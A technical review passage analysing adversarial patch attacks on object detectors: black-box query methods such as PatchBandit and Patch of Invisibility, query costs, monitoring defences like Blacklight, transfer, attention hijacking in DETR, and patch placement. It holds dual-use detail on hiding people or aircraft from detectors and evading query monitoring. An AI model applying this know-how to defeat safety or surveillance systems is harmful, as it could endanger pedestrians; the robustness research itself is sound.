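*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) made the search smaller by using BigGAN, a pretrained image generator, to create the patch. BigGAN turns a latent vector, here a list of 120 numbers, into a picture. The attack makes noisy copies of the vector, generates a patch from each and pastes the patches onto people in photographs. It then moves the vector in the direction that lowers the detector's confidence, much as NES does with pixels. Each step used 50 to 110 noisy copies, fewer than the 240 queries needed to estimate the full gradient. However, the attacker can use only patterns that BigGAN can generate.

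The universal patches were optimised on single-person photographs from the INRIA pedestrian dataset and tested on the whole dataset. The table gives the lowest average precision (AP) that each attack reached for the class "person", as reported in the 2025 revision of the paper. Sparse-RS is a random search that changes small squares. L-DETR is a detector in the attention-based DETR family.

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
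|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Patch of Invisibility | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| Sparse-RS | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Random search, latent vector | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
| NES, pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Random search, pixels | 79.6 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 67.4 | 88.7 |
| Better of two white-box attacks | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 85.9 |

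The results fit the argument about dimensions. In pixel space, NES did barely better than random search, so its gradient estimates were nearly useless. Random search over the latent vector did somewhat better than both on most detectors, which suggests the generator's images make slightly better patches than noise. Lapid and colleagues got large gains only when they estimated a gradient in the smaller latent space.

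They tried eight settings of their own attack and at most four of any rival attack, which favours their method. This can't explain its large advantage over other black-box attacks, since even the worst of the eight settings left Tiny-YOLOv3 at 33.4 AP, well below its AP under Sparse-RS. Their claim to beat white-box attacks on YOLOv5s and SSD-L is weaker, because on each detector their patch beats one of the two white-box attacks and loses to the other. It clearly beats both only on L-DETR.

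Lapid and colleagues gave every attack a budget of 110,000 queries, calculated as 110 noisy copies times 1,000 epochs. This figure counts patches, but according to their published algorithm, the attack scores each patch by its average loss over a dataset, which means sending the detector a separate image for each photograph. With 100 photographs, the budget would be 11 million queries in the usual sense. The two counts match only if the attack tested each patch on a single photograph. It may have done so, since the formula for the detection loss divides by the number of patches and not by the number of photographs. The safest description is 110,000 patch evaluations, with at least that many images sent to the detector.

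*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the search further by using plain colours instead of textures. It hides aircraft in aerial photographs with four small, single-colour squares per aircraft. If a square needs two numbers for its position and three for its colour, each aircraft adds 20 numbers to the search. The attack uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines them at random and retains the better ones. It hid 71.50% of aircraft from one YOLO model, 70.76% from another and 95.09% from Faster R-CNN. On the same detectors, an earlier black-box attack that optimised a patch's texture hid between 42.51% and 49.63%, and the stronger of two white-box attacks hid between 77.15% and 94.84%.

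Guo and colleagues also tried to find sensitive spots in advance by sliding coloured squares over each aircraft and recording how the scores changed. This raised success to about 79% on the YOLO models but lowered it to 88.21% on Faster R-CNN, and the probing itself took many queries. They then averaged the sensitive spots of 306 twin-engine jets into one map for the whole category, which let later attacks skip the probing. Those attacks hid 99.35% of the jets from Faster R-CNN and needed far fewer queries per picture than attacks with individual probing. But the total should include the queries used to build the map, and the test apparently used the same 306 jets, so the map saves queries overall only if an attacker reuses it on many other aircraft. Some pictures also needed several runs because the random search does not always succeed the first time.

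### PatchBandit and its two query counts

PatchBandit, which *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* introduced in June 2026, has the lowest query counts of any patch attack on object detectors. It makes a new patch for each image and searches for the patch's position, pixels and size together.

PatchBandit divides the picture into a grid of positions. Four features describe each position, including how close it is to a labelled object, how much texture it has and whether it touches the border. The attack models how much a patch at each position will lower the detector's confidence as a weighted sum of these features. At each iteration it draws a set of weights at random from its current probability distribution over them, places the patch where those weights predict the largest drop in confidence, and updates the distribution with the result. This procedure,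 Thompson sampling, tries uncertain positions often at first and settles on good ones as results accumulate.

After fixing the patch's position for an iteration, the attack makes several noisy copies of the patch, queries the detector with each one and updates the pixels with an NES step. If the best result has not improved for a set number of iterations, the attack enlarges the patch. The attack succeeds when the confidence of the picture's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends below 0.10. The detector may still find other objects in the picture, so the success rates are not comparable with a fall in mAP.

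PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of pictures against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, an attention-based detector. The median patch covered 8.32% of the picture on YOLOv5 and YOLOS, equivalent to 120 by 120 pixels in a 416 by 416 picture, and 0.92% on Faster R-CNN, equivalent to 40 by 40 pixels.

The paper's text and its table on patch sizes give a median of 49 queries for YOLOv5, but its main results table gives 1,079. The two figures are consistent if 49 is the number of iterations, with 22 images per iteration and one query for the clean picture (49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079). The same rule fits the two figures for Faster R-CNN, 8 and 177, and nearly all the other YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN medians in the main table. Since a query is one image sent to the detector, 1,079 is very probably the true count. The paper does not explain the difference, name the dataset, or give the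 number of pictures or the cap on queries. It also does not make clear whether the median includes failed attempts.

Both tables give 290 for YOLOS, which does not fit the rule. If that figure counts iterations of 22 images each, the attack needed about 6,400 queries. YOLOS would then take six times as many queries to attack as YOLOv5, although by the printed figures it takes just over a quarter as many.

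The main table also compares variants of the attack. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries as printed.

| Variant | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.5%, 1,079 | 89.7%, 177 | 59.1%, 290 |
| Patch grows sooner | 77.7%, 529 | 90.0%, 155 | 60.8%, 47.5 |
| No context features | 78.9%, 1,013 | 89.6%, 353 | 61.3%, 283 |
| Shortened query schedule | 69.8%, 903 | 86.8%, 177 | 53.8%, 245 |
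| Fixed size, 160 pixels | 71.1%, 133 | 79.6%, 111 | 55.4%, 35 |
| With random transformations | 79.3%, 1,582 | 87.6%, 249 | 60.2%, 288 |
| With a penalty on appearance | 78.4%, 1,035 | 89.0%, 188 | 60.2%, 297 |

The context features helped only on Faster R-CNN, where leaving them out doubled the median from 177 to 353 queries at almost the same success rate. On YOLOv5 and YOLOS, the attack did slightly better without them and used slightly fewer queries. The variant without these features still searches for a position, but with a simpler rule that mostly repeats the best choice so far and sometimes tries a random one. No variant keeps the patch in one place, so the experiments do not measure how much the position search as a whole contributes.

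Patch size has a much larger effect on the number of queries. A patch fixed at 160 pixels needed 133 queries on YOLOv5, an eighth of the full method's median, but covered 14.8% of the picture and succeeded less often. A patch fixed at 80 pixels succeeded on only 48.2% of pictures with YOLOv5, 66.2% with Faster R-CNN and 36.0% with YOLOS. The full method evidently uses most of its queries on patches that are too small. Letting the patch grow sooner halved the median number of queries on YOLOv5 without reducing the success rate, although the median patch on Faster R-CNN more than doubled in size.

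The pixel updates probably contribute little to the attack's success. On Faster R-CNN the median attack ended after eight iterations, and 22 noisy copies are far too few to estimate a gradient over the 4,800 values of a 40-pixel patch. An iteration counts as successful if any one of its copies passes the test, so the attack may often succeed by trying many noisy squares in promising places. Since the features favour positions on or near an object, some of those squares may hide the object just by covering it. A comparison with plain grey squares would settle this, but the paper reports none. The results column labelled as the fall in confidence also shows 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, although every success requires a fall of at least 0.25. The column may instead show the confidence that remained.

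### Testing the claim of a thousandfold saving

The PatchBandit paper concludes that its attack needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than Patch of Invisibility, based on 49 calls versus 110,000. Using 1,079 instead of 49 reduces the ratio from about 2,200 to about 100. If each of the 110,000 evaluations used many photographs, the ratio of images sent would be larger.

PatchBandit's patch is made for one picture, and a second picture takes about a thousand more queries. The patch of Lapid and colleagues is universal, so reusing it on new pictures takes no more queries. Neither ratio therefore measures a saving. If Lapid and colleagues tested each patch on one photograph, their attack used 110,000 queries, enough for PatchBandit to attack 102 pictures. If they used 100 photographs, the two methods would use the same number of queries at about 10,200 pictures. A camera that records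 25 frames per second produces 102 frames in about four seconds and 10,200 in under seven minutes.

PatchBandit would help against live video only if its patches also worked on new images, which they may to some extent. In a small trial with one printed patch, YOLOv5 mistook a bottle for a chair in one photograph and for a monitor in another. When the patch was moved to two new bottles, the detector still reported a bottle both times but drew the box wrongly. The attacks also differ in their target detectors and definitions of success. PatchBandit needs few queries when an attacker wants to alter a few known images, but there is little evidence that it is useful beyond that.

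### Prices, hidden scores and monitoring

On a real service, each query takes time and often costs money. At one query per second, a PatchBandit run of 1,079 queries would take 18 minutes, a run of 110,000 would take 31 hours, and a run of 11 million would take about four months. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image classifier that in 2018 charged $2.40 per thousand images after the first 2,500. At that price, 110,000 queries would cost about $260 and 11 million about $26,400. A well-funded attacker could afford even the larger sum, but a strict rate limit might stop the attack.

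Hiding the scores increases the number of queries far more. When the classifier in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments revealed only its top class and that class's score, the median rose from 11,550 queries to 49,624. It rose to 2.7 million when the classifier revealed only the label. Without a score, a small change to the image usually leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Ilyas and colleagues created a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier returned the desired label. Each count took many queries.

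Detectors that don't return scores might be a little easier to attack, because the box coordinates still carry information. Liang and colleagues' attack tries to push a box away from the object while the box's confidence is above 0.9, and targets the score only later. But all the detector attacks described here read confidence scores at some stage, and none of the papers tests what happens without them. Lapid and colleagues name this reliance on scores as a limitation of their method. In practice many attackers will have the scores. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) notes that computer vision services often return confidence scores for their top few classes.

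A service can also detect an attack from its pattern of queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing past queries and searching them for sequences that seem to be building an adversarial image. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made this fast enough for large services. Their system reduces each image to a short set of hashes, which are codes computed from samples of its pixels. Nearly identical images share many hashes, so the system detects an attack when a new query's hashes match those of earlier queries. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When it rejected every query it recognised, the attacks' success rate fell to zero, even for attackers who switched accounts.

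Li and colleagues tested only classifiers, though some of their tests allowed changes large enough for people to see. A patch attack on one picture should be just as easy to recognise, because everything outside the patch stays the same from one query to the next. But Blacklight works because ordinary users of a classifier rarely send nearly identical images, and a fixed surveillance camera sends them all day. A monitor for detectors would have to distinguish such footage from an attack, and these experiments do not show that it can.

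Chen and colleagues themselves described a class of attacks, called query blinding, designed to evade query monitoring. Panebianco and colleagues point out that newer methods can also evade it, though a firewall may still detect a sudden spike in queries. All of these defenses require the model to run on a server the attacker doesn't control, so they do not protect a detector inside a device that the attacker can buy and test in private.

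### What transfer saves and what it costs

A transfer attack requires no queries to the target, so prices, rate limits and monitoring do not affect it. The attacker uses local computation instead. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained patches on pedestrian photographs for up to 1,000 epochs, using the gradients of a single detector, and then pasted them onto people in pictures for other detectors. Such a patch is universal, and training it takes the same amount of computation however many targets the attacker has.

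Cao and colleagues argue that mAP overstates how well such patches work. mAP falls when the detector splits a person into several small boxes or finds only the upper body, but a self-driving car would brake in either case. They therefore count a picture as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. This criterion is hard to meet for any one person but easier to meet in a crowd, where the detector only has to miss one pedestrian.

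In the main comparison of eight detectors, patches succeeded on 31% to 86% of pictures when the target was not the detector they were trained on. Patches from other detectors did not always do worse than the target's own. On YOLOv2, the patch trained on YOLOv2 succeeded on 71% of pictures, while patches trained on other detectors succeeded on 51% to 68%. On YOLOv4, its own patch succeeded on only 26%, while patches from other detectors succeeded on 31% to 44%. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell which of these cases applies.

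Liang and colleagues report that their attack far surpasses transfer methods. They made images with three methods that use the gradients of Faster R-CNN, then tested them on ATSS, YOLOv3 and FCOS, which kept between 39 and 51 mAP. Under their own attack, the three detectors kept 30, 22 and 27 mAP. These figures match the scores in their transfer table for images made by querying Faster R-CNN, so their attack did not query the three targets either. The experiment therefore shows only that faint changes found by random search transferred better than changes found with gradients.

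The transfer tests of Lapid and colleagues measure more cleanly how much querying the target helps, because they use the same method to make every patch. For each of five detectors, they compared a patch made by querying that detector with patches made by querying the other four. The best transferred patch was always weaker. On SSD-L, AP was 41.6 with the best transferred patch and 37.2 with the patch made on SSD-L itself. The gap was about 8 points on Tiny-YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s, 19 on L-DETR and 28 on Tiny-YOLOv4. An attacker who could not test the four transferred patches on the target would not know which was best, and would do worse on average than these results.

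## Can a patch hide objects it does not touch?

A patch can hide objects elsewhere in the picture, because most modern detectors compute each box from a much larger area than the box itself. The effect varies widely. In the test that best isolates it, a patch in one corner lowered YOLOv2's score by about a quarter. Against one version of DETR, a corner patch covering less than 1% of the picture hid almost every object, but only when the attackers designed it to target the model's attention.

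### How a corner patch reaches a distant box

Early detectors such as R-CNN ran the network separately on each candidate region, so nothing outside a region could change that region's score. Faster R-CNN and YOLO process the whole picture in one pass and compute all their boxes from one shared grid of features.

Each value in the detector's output grid depends on a region of the picture called its receptive field, which widens with every layer of 3 by 3 filters. The first layer gives a field three pixels wide, and the second makes it five. Once the network has shrunk the picture by a factor of *s*, each further layer adds 2*s* pixels to the field's width. YOLOv2 reduces a 416-pixel picture to a 13 by 13 grid, so *s* is 32 and each layer at that stage adds 64 pixels. After a few such layers, the field spans the picture. Training rewards the detector for using an object's surroundings because,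 for example, a road makes a car more likely.

Even ordinary objects can change detections in distant parts of an image. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room. Depending on the elephant's position, Faster R-CNN stopped detecting a cup or a book, or relabelled a chair as a couch. They then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in five-pixel steps and compared the boxes before and after. The pasted object changed the result at 20.6% of positions by a loose criterion (an average overlap below 0.5 with the original boxes). The figure was 4.5% when they counted only positions where the object covered none of the original boxes.

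They suggest two causes. One is interference between features, which they showed with a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. The label changed to "cat" when they blanked out everything except the cat's pixels, and to "dog" when they filled the area outside the cat's bounding box with random noise. The other is a chain reaction in non-maximum suppression. If a pasted object removes one box, a neighbouring box that it used to suppress can reappear and suppress another.

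Some pixels in a wide receptive field have more influence than others. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes an attack on stop signs that works with a separate trigger. The attack's success rate against YOLOv5 fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away from the sign, and the trigger's influence was negligible beyond 30 centimetres. The paper attributes this to limited receptive fields and insufficient variation in position during optimisation.

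An attacker can harm a detector by covering an object, by attracting boxes to the patch, or by corrupting the context that the detector uses to recognise an object. Covering requires access to the object, and someone who can put up a poster beside a road may have no way to attach it to a pedestrian. Two studies of defences, *DetectorGuard* (2021) and *ObjectSeeker* (2022), therefore treat patches over, close to and far from an object as separate threats.

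### Boxes that gather at the patch

Liu and colleagues designed DPatch to attract boxes and become the only valid region of interest, so that the detector would treat the rest of the picture as background. Their maps showed regions gathering at the patch, and they concluded that it takes the places real objects would otherwise have occupied.

A patch could plausibly hide objects it does not touch in Faster R-CNN, which passes at most 300 regions to its second stage. If the patch raises the scores of many boxes around it, those boxes could push real objects off the list. YOLO has no such limit. Each cell makes its own predictions, and non-maximum suppression deletes only boxes that overlap, so a confident box in the corner does not by itself remove a bicycle's box on the other side of the picture. If the bicycle's box disappears, the patch has probably changed the features in the bicycle's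 own cell. The maps do not show whether other boxes vanished or the patch merely added new ones, because the share of regions at the patch rises in both cases.

Lee and Kolter also found that proposals gathered at the patch, using a loss that contains no label for it. When they plotted the confidence of YOLOv3's boxes before non-maximum suppression, most of the proposals lay at the patch, which had developed zebra stripes. The low mAP they report reflects more than the patch's effect on objects it does not touch. They placed the patch at random, so it sometimes covered objects, and their score also counts false boxes at the patch.

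### A patch that never overlaps its target

Saha and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude both covering and false boxes. They placed a 100 by 100 pixel patch near the top left corner of a 416 by 416 picture, where it took up just under 6% of the area. For each of the twenty Pascal VOC classes, they kept only pictures in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. This left 1,286 of 2,097 pictures for "person" and 73 of 98 for "sheep".

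Their loss lowers the probability of the chosen class in the grid cells that contain real objects of that class, but leaves YOLO's general object score alone. They wanted the detector to miss objects because they considered a self-driving car that overlooks a pedestrian more dangerous than one that detects too many. For the same reason, they deleted any false detections that overlapped the patch before computing mAP. Otherwise an attacker could have lowered mAP by filling the corner with false boxes, without using context.

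| Content of the corner | YOLOv2 mAP |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 76.04 |
| White square | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Out-of-context patch | 75.93 |
| Patch optimised for each picture | 55.42 |

The three control patches changed the score by at most 0.3 points, so the optimised pattern causes the damage, not the mere presence of a patch.

Universal patches did about as well. Saha and colleagues made one patch per class using half of the pictures, and on the other half the patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. The drop varied widely by class. AP fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 87.59 to 42.07 for trains, but only from 77.39 to 77.12 for dining tables. One possible reason is that aeroplanes and trains usually appear in characteristic surroundings, such as sky or railway tracks, which would give the detector more context to rely on.

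When repeated on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, where people and cars rarely reach the top left corner, the universal attack lowered AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Attacking the general object score for each picture lowered mAP on Pascal VOC from 76.04 to 58.49. Making YOLO give distant objects a chosen false class was harder. The detector reached only 18.61 mAP when scored against the false labels, compared with zero before the attack.

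Saha and colleagues describe their patches as blinding the detector to one class while sparing the others, but they report scores only for the attacked class. The experiment does show that a patch can act through context alone. With valid colours, no overlap and no credit for false boxes, YOLOv2 kept almost three quarters of its mAP, far more than DPatch's near-zero scores would suggest.

### Training a detector to use less context

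If a patch hides objects it does not touch by changing the context the detector uses, a detector that cannot use that context should be immune. To test this, Saha and colleagues replaced all the filters after YOLOv2's sixteenth layer with 1 by 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. The universal patches then had no effect, but mAP on clean images fell to 59.55. Accuracy fell most for large objects, because a small receptive field no longer covers them. AP for sofas dropped from 76.96 to 43.04, while AP for cars dropped about five points.

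Their main defence, Grad-Defense, limits context during training and adapts the limit to each object's size. Let *y* be the detector's confidence in an object with box *B*, and let *A*ᵏᵢⱼ be the output of channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*) in the sixteenth layer. The share of the confidence's sensitivity that lies at that position is

$$\hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|.$$

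The defence adds a term to the training loss,

$$L = -\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij},$$

which reaches its minimum of −1 when all of this sensitivity lies inside the box. They compared it with two other ways of discouraging context. One penalises sensitivity to the input pixels outside the box, and the other trains the detector on pictures with out-of-place objects pasted in.

| YOLOv2 model | Clean mAP | mAP with universal patches |
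|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Penalty on input pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 |
| Training with out-of-place objects | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| 1 by 1 filters after layer 16 | 59.55 | 59.57 |

Grad-Defense lowered the score on clean pictures by less than one point and cut the loss under attack from 20.6 points to 11.3. Even under attack, it scored about five points more than the immune model, so the immune model is the worse choice here, at least when patches don't touch the objects.

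Part of the improvement may come from making the patch harder to find rather than from making the model less dependent on context. Grad-Defense trains the model to have small gradients outside the box, and an attacker uses those gradients to optimise a corner patch. Testing patches transferred from the original YOLOv2 would help to separate the two effects, but Saha and colleagues made each patch with the gradients of the model under attack.

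### How a patch captures attention in DETR

DETR has no small receptive field to begin with. Its convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of feature vectors, called tokens, and its encoder then lets every token draw on every other. For each token the encoder computes three internal vectors, called a query, a key and a value. With vectors of length *d*, the output for token *i* is

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt d\right)}.$$

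The weight *a*ᵢⱼ is large when the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*. The weights for each token add up to 1, so any weight on the patch leaves less for the rest of the picture. YOLO's cells do not share a fixed total in this way.

Suppose an image has 625 tokens that all match a given query equally well, so each receives an attention weight of 0.0016. If an attacker raises the patch token's match score by 6.4, that token receives about half of the weight, and a rise of 11 brings it to 99%. If the patch token's key matches every query this well, the patch dominates the attention output at every location.

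Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that this can happen in trained models. The queries often lie close together, at some distance from the keys, so an attacker who moves one key towards them makes it the best match for most of them at once. The trained matrices that compute queries and keys also strongly amplify their inputs, so changing a single token can move its key a long way.

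An ordinary gradient attack tends not to exploit this weakness. The exponential function in the formula often makes the weights barely respond to small changes in the picture. In DETR's inner encoder layers, the gradient through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. The optimiser therefore changes what the patch's token contributes but barely changes how much weight the token receives.

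Lovisotto and colleagues' method, Attention-Fool, adds a term that rewards high matches directly, before the exponential. For one attention head (DETR computes several sets of attention weights in parallel) and *n* tokens, it is

$$L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{q_j \cdot k_p}{\sqrt d},$$

where *p* is the patch's token. Against DETR, they applied the term to the first encoder layer, used the head with the highest value, and combined it with an ordinary loss that pushes every output towards "no object".

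They tested 100 COCO images whose shorter side was 800 pixels, running 1,000 iterations with the patch near the top left corner. Like Saha and colleagues, they ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch. The four models extract features with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, either as standard or with twice the grid resolution ("fine grid" below). Each cell gives mAP by the strict COCO rule, first with the ordinary loss and then with the attention term added.

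| Patch size in pixels | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, fine grid | ResNet-101 | ResNet-101, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| 48 × 48 | 42.08, 34.88 | 27.69, 18.94 | 37.89, 9.80 | 41.32, 17.05 |
| 56 × 56 | 37.74, 28.19 | 24.13, 14.68 | 32.06, 3.30 | 38.28, 6.82 |
| 64 × 64 | 34.91, 21.03 | 17.67, 7.34 | 31.76, 2.07 | 34.71, 4.19 |

The largest patch covered less than 0.64% of the picture, about a ninth of the share that Saha and colleagues' patch covered. The attention term lowered the score in every case, with by far the biggest effect on the ResNet-101 models. On the standard ResNet-101 model, using the attention term alone, with no loss term on the detector's output, reduced mAP to 2.05. Based on a further test, the paper attributes the damage to the one targeted token, so the damage probably spread through attention rather than through the receptive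 fields of the convolutional layers.

The standard ResNet-50 model kept 21.03 mAP, so the weakness is more severe in some DETR models than in others. The attack is also white-box and optimises the patch for a given picture at a fixed position, so these results do not show that one poster could stop DETR from detecting objects in whatever scene it appears.

### Why some tests found transformers harder to attack

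Other experiments suggest that DETR and its relatives withstand patches fairly well. Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) put stickers of random size and position on 128 COCO pictures in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*. DETR scored 51.2 mAP, between YOLOv5 at 54.8 and Faster R-CNN at 49.5. It still detected the objects correctly when a sticker overlapped none of them, although in one example it labelled the sticker a person with 96% confidence.

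Zou and colleagues give no scores for the same pictures without stickers, so the size of any loss is unknown. They also do not describe optimising the stickers against any of the three detectors. The mild result is unsurprising if the stickers were not made to disrupt attention or suppress distant boxes. Rosenfeld and colleagues' pasted objects rarely changed boxes they did not cover, and Saha and colleagues' control patches had no measurable effect.

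Black-box patches can also do less damage to attention-based detectors. Under Lapid and colleagues' attack, L-DETR kept a larger share of its score than any of the four convolutional detectors. Lovisotto and colleagues' results with image classifiers may explain this. They attacked ViT-B, an attention-based classifier, with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the corner. A black-box random search reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 49.8%, and an ordinary gradient attack reduced it to 13.5%. A better optimiser lowered it to 3.1%, and adding the attention term lowered it to 0.1%. The convolutional classifier ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 70.8% under random search and 49.0% under the strongest gradient attack they tried on it.

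How robust a transformer appears thus depends heavily on the attack. Attackers who see only scores may still find attention hard to exploit, so the black-box results remain relevant to them, but those results do not show that the model itself is robust.

### Deformable attention and newer detectors

Many successors of DETR use deformable attention, which reduces the amount of computation. Each query reads from only a few points, often four, and the model predicts the positions of these points from the query's own features. With *K* points, the output for query *q* is

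$$z_q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\, x\left(p_q + \Delta p_{qk}\right),$$

where *x* gives the features at a position, *p*_q is a reference point, Δ*p*_qk is the predicted offset and *A*_qk is the weight. An attacker can no longer capture every query by altering one key, because most queries never read from the patch's position.

In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) confirmed that attacks on ordinary attention did little against Deformable DETR, even with larger patches. They then attacked the offsets. In their collaborative attack, one patch redirects the reading points towards a second patch, whose pattern makes the detector fail. In a simpler version, a single patch does both. Both versions reduced AP to 0 on COCO with patches covering less than 0.4% of a 768 by 768 picture.

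The attack's strength still depended on distance. Adding more target patches strengthened it, which Alam and colleagues attributed to a shorter average distance from each pixel to the nearest target. Evenly spaced patches also worked better than randomly placed ones. But the attack could cross from one camera to another. In a system that combines seven views of the same scene, patches in only some of the views still disrupted detection, because tokens in one view can attend to tokens in all the others.

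The zero scores call for some caution. Alam and colleagues tested on 40 frames, with full access to the model. They add the pattern to the picture without limiting its strength and describe no step that keeps the colour values within the valid range. As with DPatch, the result may not carry over to a printable patch.

Two studies from 2026 extend the evidence to newer detectors, although neither tests a distant patch on them. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) changed every pixel of the picture by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Their attack replaces the normal pattern of attention at the objects with a disordered one. In ten iterations it reduced DETR from 42.1 mAP to 0.97, and a version of DINO, a leading detector with deformable attention, from 56.8 to 1.44. Random noise of the same strength left them at 39.9 and 56.2. The largest of the eight detectors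 they tested, with over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 11.56.

These results show that both kinds of attention are fragile, but an attacker who can alter the whole picture has far more freedom than one with a patch in the corner. The study also supports the argument about flat gradients, because DETR kept 7.96 mAP when Jayasundara and colleagues optimised the final attention weights, but only 0.97 when they optimised the matches from which the model computes those weights. Their comparison with Attention-Fool is less informative. They list 21.0 mAP under that attack against a clean score of 42.1, but the 21.0 comes from Lovisotto and colleagues' 100 pictures, where the clean score was 53.00, and from the model the attack harmed least.

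Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, argue for placing the patch on the object. They found that attention weakens with distance and that a patch disturbs nearby areas most, so their attack strengthens the link between the patch and the object beneath it. They made the patches on DETR and tested them on five related detectors, using photographs of pedestrians. Mean AP for people fell by 57.67 points on average, compared with 35.76 for an older method that targets attention across the whole image. Deformable DETR fell from 81.19 to 24.57. DINO was the most resistant, falling from 84.98 to 46.53.

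Evidence on distant patches is thus thinnest for the newest architectures. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a September 2026 review, found the same gap in aerial surveillance. Of the 26 papers in the review that use a specific detector, 21 tested a version of YOLO and only 4 tested a transformer or a similar design. Even results on older YOLO models may not carry over to newer ones, because almost every aerial attack in the review minimises the general object score, which YOLOv8 no longer computes.

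## How much does the patch's position change the result?

How much position matters depends largely on how the attacker trained the patch. A patch optimised for one spot can lose most of its effect if it is moved slightly. Optimising at random positions produces a patch that works over much of the image, although it has less effect on objects far from it. Liu and colleagues went further and described DPatch's effect as independent of location.

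### DPatch's test of position

The claim rests on one comparison, in which Liu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with a 20 by 20 pixel patch that targeted the class "bike". They trained one version at a fixed position and another at random positions. After 200,000 iterations, the detector's score had fallen from 75.10 mAP to 25.14 with the fixed patch and 25.51 with the randomly placed one. The twenty class scores listed for the fixed patch average 25.41, so 25.14 is probably a misprint, which would make the real difference about 0.1 points. No class score differs by more than one point between the two patches.

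The proposed explanation is that both detectors examine the whole image, so a patch that becomes the only valid region should do so wherever it is placed.

The test supports only the narrower claim that a patch trained and tested at random positions does as much damage on average as one trained and tested in a single place. The fixed patch apparently never moved, so the test does not show what happens when an attacker trains a patch in one place and uses it in another. The average also hides the best and worst positions, and Liu and colleagues did not break the scores down by the distance between the patch and each object. They also did not repeat the test with the "cow" or "tv" patches, which were far stronger than "bike". DPatch's pixel values are unrestricted, which may let it affect objects farther away than a patch with valid colours could.

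### Training in one place and testing in another

Pavlitskaya and colleagues moved a patch away from where they had trained it. They attacked YOLOv3 with 100 × 100 pixel patches on 416 × 416 pixel COCO images. They trained one patch in the centre of the image, another at random positions, and a third inside a window that started at the centre and widened with each epoch. Their success rate again excludes objects that a plain white patch would also have hidden.

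| Position during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the centre, tested there | 95% |
| Fixed at the centre, then moved | 18.2% |
| Widening window, one position per batch | 68.3% |
| Widening window, one position per picture | 69.2% |
| Random, one position per batch | 72.1% |
| Random, one position per picture | 73.5% |

According to the paper's text, success fell to around 18% when the patch moved by as little as one pixel. The table gives 18.2% as the fixed patch's mean, so the figure may describe moved patches in general rather than a one-pixel shift. An attacker gains about 21 points by training the patch for the exact position where it will appear, but loses far more if it appears elsewhere.

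The widening window was meant to combine quick early progress with later freedom of movement, but it did about four points worse than random placement. That gap is close to the 3.75% by which success varied between random seeds. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues also varied colour, rotation and size in training, the gap grew to 20 points: random placement averaged 56.1% and the window 35.8%. They conclude that the patch should move over the whole picture from as early as possible.

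The coarse grid inside the network may explain why a tiny shift matters so much. A detector that shrinks the picture by a factor of 32 has one grid cell for every 32 pixels of width and height. Moving a patch by 32 pixels shifts most of its features over by one cell, but moving it by one pixel changes which parts of the pattern the filters sample, so the coarse layers receive different values. A patch that has appeared in only one alignment can depend on fine detail that the shift destroys. Testing shifts of a whole cell would show whether this is the main cause, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues do not report any.

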